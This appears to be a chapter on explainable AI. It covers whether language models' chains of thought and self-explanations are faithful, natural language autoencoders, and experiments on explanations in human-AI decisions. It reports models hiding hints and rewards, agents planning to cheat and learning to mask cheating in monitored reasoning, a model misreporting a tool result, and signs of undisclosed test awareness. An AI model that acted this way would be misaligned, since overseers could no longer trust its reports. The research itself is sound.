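None of these experiments directly tests Weld and Bansal's claim that asking questions will reveal what a simplified explanation hides. Kruschel and colleagues come closest, since they asked people to find a model's errors, but their graphs already showed how the whole model worked. A direct test would give people an explanation with a known error, such as the rule that low debt decides the outcome, and count how many found the error by asking questions. It should also count how many stopped early and were satisfied.

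A system could also look for the errors itself. Before showing Ana the low-debt rule, the lender's program could compare it with the model on all 16 possible applicants, find the four mismatches, and warn her that the rule is wrong about people with a clean record and a stable job. For a larger model, it could check a sample of cases close to hers. The chat that used participants' own reasons also steered the conversation and had no measurable benefit, but it directed people to the features they had named, not to cases where an explanation failed. Been Kim and colleagues propose a still more active explainer in "agentic interpretability", where a language model would work out what the user misunderstands and try to correct it.

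## Language models that explain their own answers

In the chat systems described so far, a language model reported on another program, such as a decision tree. Language models now also make decisions themselves, and a user can ask one for its reasons.

Suppose the lender replaces its model with a language model that reads each application and writes a decision. It rejects Ana's application and gives high debt as the reason. If she asks why it approved Cara, it replies in a sentence or two. If she doesn't follow, it rephrases the answer in simpler words, and if she objects, it responds to the objection. It can do most of what Miller's imaginary arthropod program did. Herrera wants explanations to vary with the audience, such as a technical comparison for a developer or an analogy for a patient. A language model can write either on request.

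None of this makes the explanation faithful. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers turn the text so far into activations, which are long lists of numbers, and it uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model produces its reason for refusing Ana the same way it produced the refusal. Some of its earlier activations can influence the reason, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the reason describes them. The model has also learned from human writing how people justify refusing a loan, and that alone could produce a convincing sentence about debt.

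### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. If a model is asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm, it might write that 5² + 12² = 169, that the long side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. Models often do better on such problems when they write out the steps.

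Because the model computes each token from the text before it, the written 13 can help cause the answer 30. A reason that Ana requests after she is refused cannot have helped cause the refusal, but it might still be true, just as a loan officer might correctly remember why she refused someone. A chain of thought might also have no influence on the answer, since the activations may already make one answer more likely before the model writes the first step.

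Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation:

- causal relevance: replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer;
- causal dependence: the answer comes from the written steps and not from something else;
- completeness: the steps include every factor that was critical to the answer;
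- soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

They illustrate dependence by imagining a false hint added to the triangle problem, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If the model copies the 32 and never mentions the hint, the geometry in its explanation was not the reason for its answer.

Their soundness differs from the soundness discussed so far, which requires everything in an explanation to be true of the model. Theirs is also a strange condition for faithfulness, because a faithful account of a model that reasons badly has to include the bad reasoning, as with the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. Barez and colleagues concede this, yet still call the four conditions jointly necessary. Their completeness condition is more reasonable, because it lets a chain of thought leave out most of the computation as long as it includes what mattered.

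### Reasons that do not match the computation

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model used several paths in parallel. Some features worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others did part of the calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

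This mistake is like using the rule to describe the lender's table program. The explanation about carrying fits the answer, 95, but not the process that produced it. That wouldn't matter to a child learning to add, but it could mislead someone trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong, because a method based on approximate lookup may fail on different sums from one based on carrying.

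Researchers can catch some false explanations without looking inside the model. They add something to the prompt that influences the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

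Yanda Chen and colleagues put the hint in plain words, such as "the answer is C". The models usually gave the suggested answer, and often would have given a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a study by James Chua and Owain Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had not had the same training in reasoning, so such training seems to help. But DeepSeek-R1's rate differed between the two studies, so it probably depends on the hints and on what counts as a mention. Neither figure measures how honest the model's reasoning is in general.

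Sometimes the written steps are false. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that appeared to calculate a cosine as 0.8 and then used that value to reach 4. The internal evidence indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

These models are old by 2026 standards, and there is less evidence about newer ones. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions that implied a reward for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They caution that the behaviour is brittle. In the example they print, the model replied only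 with the number 42, so it gave no reason rather than a false one. This is therefore weaker evidence against self-explanations than the trigonometry problem, but it does show a recent model acting on an influence it did not mention.

### What the tests can and cannot establish

Zaman and Srivastava, who had also tested how reliable faithfulness tests are, warned that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues mention this objection but reply only that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is a serious risk.

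The objection has more merit than that, because a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. Suppose a model has worked out most of a problem and leans towards C, then chooses C because of a hint. Its written steps could all have contributed to the answer. The explanation would be like the letter that told Ana about her debt but not about her job. In the trigonometry example, by contrast, the steps misreported where the 0.8 came from. Counting how often models mention a hint does not distinguish between these two cases.

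A good score can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may admit to using a hint and still write other steps that played no part in its answer.

Another kind of test deletes or alters a written step. Tamera Lanham and colleagues removed the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues conclude that such steps fail the condition of causal relevance. But they report that networks often have several routes to an answer, so that when researchers block one, another takes over. In that case the test has the same flaw as testing Ben's faults one at a time, because a step the model can do without may still have contributed when it was there. If the answer does change, it may be because the edited text is unlike anything the model would have written, which is the same problem that grey squares cause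 in photographs.

A close reader can sometimes see that a model's written steps do not lead to its answer, so the model must have reached it some other way. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found chains of thought in which a model made an error and later used the correct value without comment, for example giving the long side of a triangle as 16 and then adding 13 instead. On very hard mathematics problems, models sometimes made a nonsensical leap and still reached the right answer.

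Barez and colleagues trace these failures to a mismatch between how a language model computes and how it writes. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise the eight times table and do the division, all at the same time. A chain of thought is a single sequence and usually describes only one route. Its explanations are therefore likely to be incomplete, but they need not be false, because a model could truthfully write that it had recognised the eight times table without implying that it had done nothing else.

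### When the model needs the written steps

Several researchers have more confidence in chains of thought. Some problems are too hard for a language model to solve without writing down intermediate results, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. The text is then part of the computation, so reading it is informative even if it leaves things out. Scott Emmons and colleagues found that when models need the chain of thought to complete a task, they have difficulty hiding what they are doing from a reader.

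Practical evidence supports this view. Bowen Baker and colleagues read the chains of thought of AI agents in training and found plans to cheat, that is, to earn a high score without doing the task properly. When an agent writes down some of its plan, the reader can predict what it will do next, so someone watching for cheating doesn't need a complete account of the computation. By Weld and Bansal's standard, such text has some value as an explanation even when it is incomplete.

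Baker and colleagues also found that when they rewarded agents for chains of thought that looked innocent, the agents learned to write innocent-looking text while still cheating. The text was still readable but no longer useful for detecting the cheating. Rewarding explanations for how they look during training therefore carries the same danger as choosing them because people find them convincing.

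Writing out its reasoning may improve a model's answers even if the meaning of the words doesn't matter. Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained models that solved certain problems only when they could first produce a string of meaningless dots. Another study found that models trained on corrupted reasoning could do about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. The benefit in these cases may come from the extra computation that each token allows. To find out whether the meaning matters, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Barez and colleagues conclude that faithfulness needs testing task by task, which seems right, though it takes a lot of work.

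People also rationalise, so this could be seen as holding language models to a higher standard. Barez and colleagues reply that professionals' reasons can usually be checked against documents, that nobody trains people to keep their stated reasons apart from their real ones, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations but have no right to inspect someone's brain. The first reply is the weakest, since a lender could check a language model's reasons against Ana's file just as easily as a loan officer's. The third is the strongest because it gives a reason to expect more from a model than from a person.

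Many researchers have relied on chains of thought without such tests. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, as of June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought, and used GPT-4o to classify excerpts. It classified 217 papers as relying on the written reasoning as an account of the model's computation, for instance to diagnose errors or argue that a system was safe. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37). The total is approximate, because a language model did most of the classifying. It is also somewhat dated, since Chen and colleagues published their results on hints only a month before the collection ended.

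### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

Ana could also ask the language model what change would have got her the loan. This kind of self-explanation is unusually easy to test, because anyone who can run the model can make the change and see whether the model then approves the loan.

Harry Mayne and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models are poor at identifying what change would alter their answer. When asked for such a change, the models usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest one, they usually gave a change too small to alter the answer. If a model told Ana that an applicant with a stable job, low debt, a clean record and a guarantor would get the loan, it would be right, but she would not learn which of her faults mattered. If it told her to pay off a tenth of her debt, she might do so and be refused again.

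The lender could guard against the second failure by running every altered application through the model before showing Ana the answer, and discarding those that fail. Each run should take place in a fresh conversation, because a model that can see its earlier claim may decide the new case to match it, like a loan officer who starts to apply a reason because she gave it.

### Putting activations into words

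Sree Harsha Tanneru and colleagues tried to make chains of thought more faithful by penalising inconsistencies during training. Barez and colleagues report that this only partly worked, and that on complex problems the models often reverted to plausible steps that had not caused the answer. Other researchers train a second model to describe the first one's activations instead of relying on the first one's own account.

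One way to do this is to train a model on cases where researchers already know what an activation should contain. They might instruct one model to write about quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation, and train another model to answer questions about the topic from the activation alone. Adam Karvonen and colleagues call this second model an activation oracle. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a related method that inserts a single internal feature into a model's input and trains the model to write what the feature stands for. The model can then describe features it was not trained on.

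The weakness of this approach is that the known cases are narrow, and the most important questions in an audit are usually ones nobody knew to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simply rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When questioned about a request to bypass an electronic lock, one oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names.

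Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, needs no known answers. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the two copies learn to minimise the average squared distance between them,

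L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

Training has two stages. First, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes summaries of many pieces of text. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. In the second stage, the two train together. The verbaliser describes an activation, and the reconstructor reconstructs it from the description. The verbaliser earns more reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, and training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring it closer.

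Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The first stage of training reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the second reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

This score does not reward the verbaliser for making true or even readable statements. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text as the score rose. Starting from summaries and penalising the verbaliser for drifting from its initial style kept the text readable.

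### What the descriptions have revealed

The descriptions have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, as though the user were really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

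In another case, the model had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate analysis of the network's features supported this.

The researchers also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes in the activations. When they replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions from the odd-number experiment, Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers much more often. Editing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the end of a couplet about half the time.

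In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models trained to conceal a secret word. They computed the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, then put it into words. For most of the models, the resulting text revealed the secret word.

But the descriptions also contain made-up details. One description, of a passage on Korean historical records, named a source that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. In their study, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026)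 reports that, with the standard training method, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour as training went on, but also included more unsupported details. The two studies used different models and measures, so both may be right. Chen proposes training the verbaliser on how well its text fits the whole range of activations compatible with it, instead of a single one. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

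### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction is the wrong test. The reconstructor only needs to know which activation to rebuild, and a text can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose a clerk has to find Ana's file among thousands. The note "applied on Tuesday, has a guarantor, lives on Mill Street" would be enough, although it does not explain why she was refused. If the note also said "refused because she has no savings", the clerk would still find the file even if that were false, so his success would be no evidence that the reason was true.

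Their example describes an activation as one that "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. The claim about softening bad news provides the explanation, but it could be false without lowering the score.

They contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The internal evidence suggested that the model first reached Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed this way. The reconstruction score does not test a prediction like this and, like a surrogate's fidelity, can be high even when the explanation is false.

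Chalnev, who independently developed a similar autoencoder, reached much the same view of its descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers sorted the same activations better than the descriptions did.

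In the worst case, the two copies might develop a code in which words lose their ordinary meaning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found this in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. Pairs trained together consistently came to depend on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was apparently using the ordinary meaning. This does not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because a false statement also keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

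Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing with it. They add that if the score favoured true claims, false ones should have become rarer during training, but they did not.

The objection is right about the score but weaker against the edits, because changing "reward" to "penalty" was an intervention that changed the model's behaviour in the predicted direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have acted like a new instruction, and that the result does not show the activation to be a belief. Even if they are right, the result does show that something in that activation influenced the choice, which may be enough for someone who wants to predict or correct the model.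 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves sensibly advise treating each description as a hypothesis and testing it.

This advice is hardest to follow in the most important cases, such as safety testing. The researchers used their autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a safety test without mentioning it. The signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model's own text never mentioned a test. They also appeared in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The signs became more frequent when the researchers pushed the activations towards awareness of being tested, and tended to become less frequent when they made the tests more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that only registered artificial-sounding prompts would have behaved the same way, and there is no independent record of what the model believed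 to show which explanation is right.

The paper acknowledges this uncertainty, but the public announcement makes much stronger claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" and presents the method as turning those thoughts into text. A regulator who read only the announcement might treat a description as the model's own admission of wrongdoing, or treat the lack of any mention of wrongdoing as proof that there was none.

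### Teaching the user

An autoencoder's descriptions are long, repetitive and partly invented, so they suit a specialist with time to check them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that a language model help the user understand how it works over several turns of conversation. The model keeps track of what she knows and where she is confused, and offers clarifications she hasn't asked for. She in turn forms a better picture of how the model behaves.

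Kim and colleagues mainly hope that people could learn from machines what no person yet knows. An earlier project taught chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. Kim and colleagues imagine a language model that teaches such ideas as a tutor would, finding out that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positions, and setting puzzles just beyond her ability. They also propose questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. If the model gave false accounts of itself, it would then have to keep them consistent with changes the researchers had made and could see.

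They acknowledge that a conversation covers only what the user and the model happen to bring up, so it may miss important behaviour, and that the method assumes a model that cooperates. For models that may be deceptive, and for high-stakes safety work, they recommend examining the internals instead. They also acknowledge that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, but argue that the user and the model can find out together by trying cases and looking at the results. This answer has merit because the results come from running the model, not from its description of itself.

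Conversations like this are hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method, so no two runs are alike. Simulated users are only a rough substitute for people. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the user can predict what the model will do in new cases, or whether she can get it to behave better. The model could write a summary at the end for others to inspect.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that these difficulties are more fundamental, because what a user ends up believing about the model depends on how the conversation went. This makes results hard to reproduce and causes hard to isolate. The paper adds that fluent reasons need not reflect the model's computation, and that a model may invent things when asked about its own limitations.

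The path matters less if the lender reruns the model to answer each question, as in the earlier chat window. Suppose Ana asks about her debt, and another applicant with the same file asks about her job. With reruns, they will get different but true answers, which they could combine. If the answers come from the model's own account of itself, Ana may hear that only debt counts, and the other applicant that only a job does.

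## Checking the decision instead of explaining the model

Suppose the lender lets a loan officer make the decisions again and uses the model only to advise her. The model recommends refusing Ana, and the officer needs to know whether that is the right decision. A faithful account of how the model reached its recommendation might not help her much, because a model can correctly apply a rule that is bad at predicting who will repay.

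### What the explanation is for

An engineer who is debugging the model needs a faithful explanation, since a fault that exists only in a surrogate model isn't worth fixing. The explanation doesn't have to be simple, because she has time and training, or interactive, if she can rerun the model herself. Even so, a rough explanation may be enough, as it was with the husky classifier.

Ana, who wants to contest a refusal, needs a simple and faithful explanation, but it only has to cover her own case. She could do without a conversation if the letter covered everything she might need to ask about, including the facts the lender has on record about her.

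People who want to learn about a subject, like the participants in the exercise experiment, often don't need explanations that are faithful to the model. The reasons they read have to be simple enough to absorb and true about the subject, even if the model's advice was not based on them. Faithfulness matters again when people hope to learn something from the model that people don't yet know, as the chess grandmasters did from AlphaZero.

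The remaining purpose of an explanation is to help people decide whether to follow a system's advice. Weld and Miller both first asked for better explanations of the system. By 2023, Weld was arguing that an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to this decision, and Miller was proposing that the system should often give no advice.

### Whether explanations improve a team

Many experiments had seemed to show that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), including Weld and LIME's lead author Ribeiro, pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in the studies they reviewed was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that made people agree with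 the AI would therefore have raised their scores, and removing the people would have raised accuracy further.

Bansal and colleagues therefore set a higher standard, complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. They recruited 1,626 people online and chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and others did the same for book reviews. The AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly. A third group answered 20 questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65%.

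Each version of each task had about 100 participants after screening. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation covered either the AI's top answer, its top two answers, or its top answer with the second added only when confidence was low. For the reviews, either LIME or one of the researchers chose the words to highlight. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for beating the AI.

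In every version with AI help, the person and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, those who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer scored 88%. No explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

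The averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions, but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there. Explanations written by a person did no better than LIME's, although participants who saw the human-written ones were more likely to call the AI's help useful.

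The confidence score was hard to improve on because the researchers had adjusted it to match how often the AI was right about reviews. Explanations might add more when a model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. The participants were crowd workers doing low-stakes tasks, so the results may not hold for doctors or loan officers. But the experiments on persuasive narratives and conversational assistants also found that explanations increase agreement with wrong advice.

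Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should inform people rather than just convince them. One design they suggested is an AI that summarises the best evidence for each option without choosing one.

### An answer the user can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation is useful to a decision-maker to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer.

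Suppose someone has to decide whether there is a path through a maze, and the AI answers yes and draws one. Finding a path might take her a long time, but she can quickly check whether the drawn one crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the AI's answer is correct. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove the answer wrong, since another path may exist, but she can reject it and solve the maze herself.

The same kind of explanation is much less useful if there are three exits and she has to find the nearest. A path to the AI's recommended exit is no help without the distances to the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would lead to complementary performance. But she would still have to trust that each path was the shortest, which is harder to check than whether it crosses a wall.

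When answers are easy to check, even a poor adviser can help. If the AI is right a fraction a of the time, the user alone is right a fraction h of the time, and she can always tell when the AI is right, the team's expected accuracy is

a + (1 − a)h.

A person who is right 80% of the time would improve to 82% with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. This assumes that she is also right on 80% of the questions the AI gets wrong.

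The same kind of explanation can let a reader check one decision but not another. For example, if an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted article, the highlight is enough to confirm the answer. But if it says a film review is favourable and highlights the opening praise for the special effects, the reader can't tell from the highlight that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

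The film example also shows why faithfulness may not help. Even if the praise did lead the model to its answer, the answer would still be wrong. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a user who sees that reason still has to solve the problem from scratch. Other faithful explanations, such as all the weights in a large linear model, are too long to check.

An unfaithful explanation can still let people verify a decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the one was a false description of how it added 36 and 59, but a child who followed those steps would confirm that the answer was 95. Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

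Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. Complementary performance occurred in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough to achieve it without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already published, and "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement. Experiments that vary how easy an answer is to check would be a better test.

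The theory also implies that explanations will often fail. Two loan applicants can have identical files, and one may repay while the other defaults. On the day she decides, the officer could check whether their debts were recorded correctly, but no explanation could let her verify a prediction about whether either of them will repay.

### Dropping the recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller thinks AI systems should usually be more like Prudence, and calls this approach evaluative AI. When he described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though the names may have influenced them.

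He now describes contrastive explanation, which he did much to define, as a way of persuading people to accept a recommendation. An explanation of why the system chose A rather than B gives the case for A and against B, but leaves out the case for B, which a person needs if the system is wrong. He would still use contrast to compare any two options the user chooses.

Tim Miller bases his proposal for evaluative AI on research into how experts decide. In a study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is meant to support this process, mainly for important decisions that people have time to consider.

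In Miller's example, a doctor is diagnosing a mark on a patient's back. The system first highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without ranking them: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. The doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma and selects it. The system then lists the evidence for this diagnosis (the mark's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the mark's asymmetrical shape, itchiness and recent change of colour).

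To show how strong each piece of evidence is, the system could use a measure described in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), the weight of evidence:

weight = log [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)].

Positive weights support the hypothesis and negative weights count against it. In an invented example, three diagnoses are equally likely at first. Bleeding occurs in 60% of basal cell carcinomas, 20% of melanomas and 10% of actinic keratoses, and a recent colour change occurs in 10%, 60% and 20% respectively. Bleeding is four times as common in basal cell carcinoma as in the other two on average, so its weight for basal cell carcinoma is +2, using base-2 logarithms. The other weights are calculated the same way.

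| Diagnosis | Bleeding | Recent colour change | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basal cell carcinoma | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Melanoma | −0.8 | +2 | +1.2 |
| Actinic keratosis | −2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The doctor sees that the two signs cancel out for her first idea. She selects melanoma and finds that the colour change supports it more strongly than the bleeding counts against it. If a relative tells her that the colour change is only sunburn, she can ignore that column, and basal cell carcinoma becomes the best supported diagnosis again. A system that output "melanoma, because of the colour change" would have made this shift harder to see. She also has to consider how harmful each mistake would be, and might order a biopsy even if melanoma were the less likely diagnosis. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help with such value judgements.

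The weights come from a model, so they can be wrong in the same ways as a recommendation. The system has also set aside four diagnoses, which the doctor may not think to look at. Miller accepts that people might ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it will probably take more effort than following advice.

### Tests of evaluative AI

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled comparison. In it, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. Participants estimated how likely each price was, and the last column of the table gives an error score for these estimates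 (lower is better).

| Version | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Error score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction with evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on every price | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence on every price had significantly lower error scores than either of the other groups, and took no longer. But people benefit from doubting a model that is wrong half the time. Those who saw the evidence rejected about 21 percentage points more of the wrong predictions than those who saw a prediction, and 7 points more of the right ones. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about three-quarters of the time, the extra predictions they rejected would mostly be right ones.

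Le and colleagues report that all participants chose a medium price for one house, which the evidence favoured most strongly, but the actual price was high. They call this "deceptive evidence" and offer no remedy yet. In the position paper *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, which includes no experiment, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose using formal models of argument to make such evidence easier to contest, and letting several AI systems debate it.

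In a later study, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no help. Three groups received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Of these, one saw only the recommendation, one also got an explanation, and one also got tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had the tools but no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People without a recommendation took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

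Benk and Miller argue that recommendations nevertheless changed how people decided. They measured how much evidence people needed before accepting that a theme was present:

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)].

The threshold for accepting a theme is calculated from H, the share of real themes a person accepts, and F, the share of false themes she accepts. Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. At a threshold of zero, she is as likely to miss a real theme as to accept a false one, and a higher threshold means that she demands more evidence. The estimated threshold was 1.16 for people without help. Recommendations lowered it by 0.19 alone and by 0.34 with an explanation. The tools without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant.

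The title calls this shift a bias, but people without help were already very reluctant to accept a theme, so the recommendations moved people closer to zero. Whether that is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. The shift would be worrying for the forensic analysts in Benk and Miller's introduction, who might accuse an innocent person. The paper also claims that experts are just as susceptible, but its participants were lay people with differing knowledge of the task.

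### Showing people the evidence

Evaluative AI changes several things at once, whereas *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google DeepMind, tested what happens when a system simply shows its sources. The AI in the study checked 1,918 sentences written by the language model Gemini and judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Different groups, averaging 72 people each, then received either no help or one of nine kinds of help from the AI.

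Only search results with selected quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved people's accuracy on these 280 sentences. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, they raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments neither misled people nor helped them.

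Accepting the AI's confident verdicts and giving the other sentences, with quotations, to several people produced an overall accuracy of 91.3%. In a later round, participants from the same pool had had more practice, and those without help were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. Help that works for beginners may therefore be useless or harmful to experienced people.

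Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between sources and explanations in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Participants checked claims that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the claims were wrong. Participants who saw the three most relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as those who saw the whole article, and faster. Those who read a language model's explanation were also fast, but noticed fewer errors. The researchers had instructed that model to justify every answer, including the false ones. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have done better.

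People look at evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) first asked a few testers whether claims were true. The testers often read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. In the main experiment, 208 people overwhelmingly rated the evidence as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right or gave an explanation. They consulted the evidence less often when they had an explanation in words.

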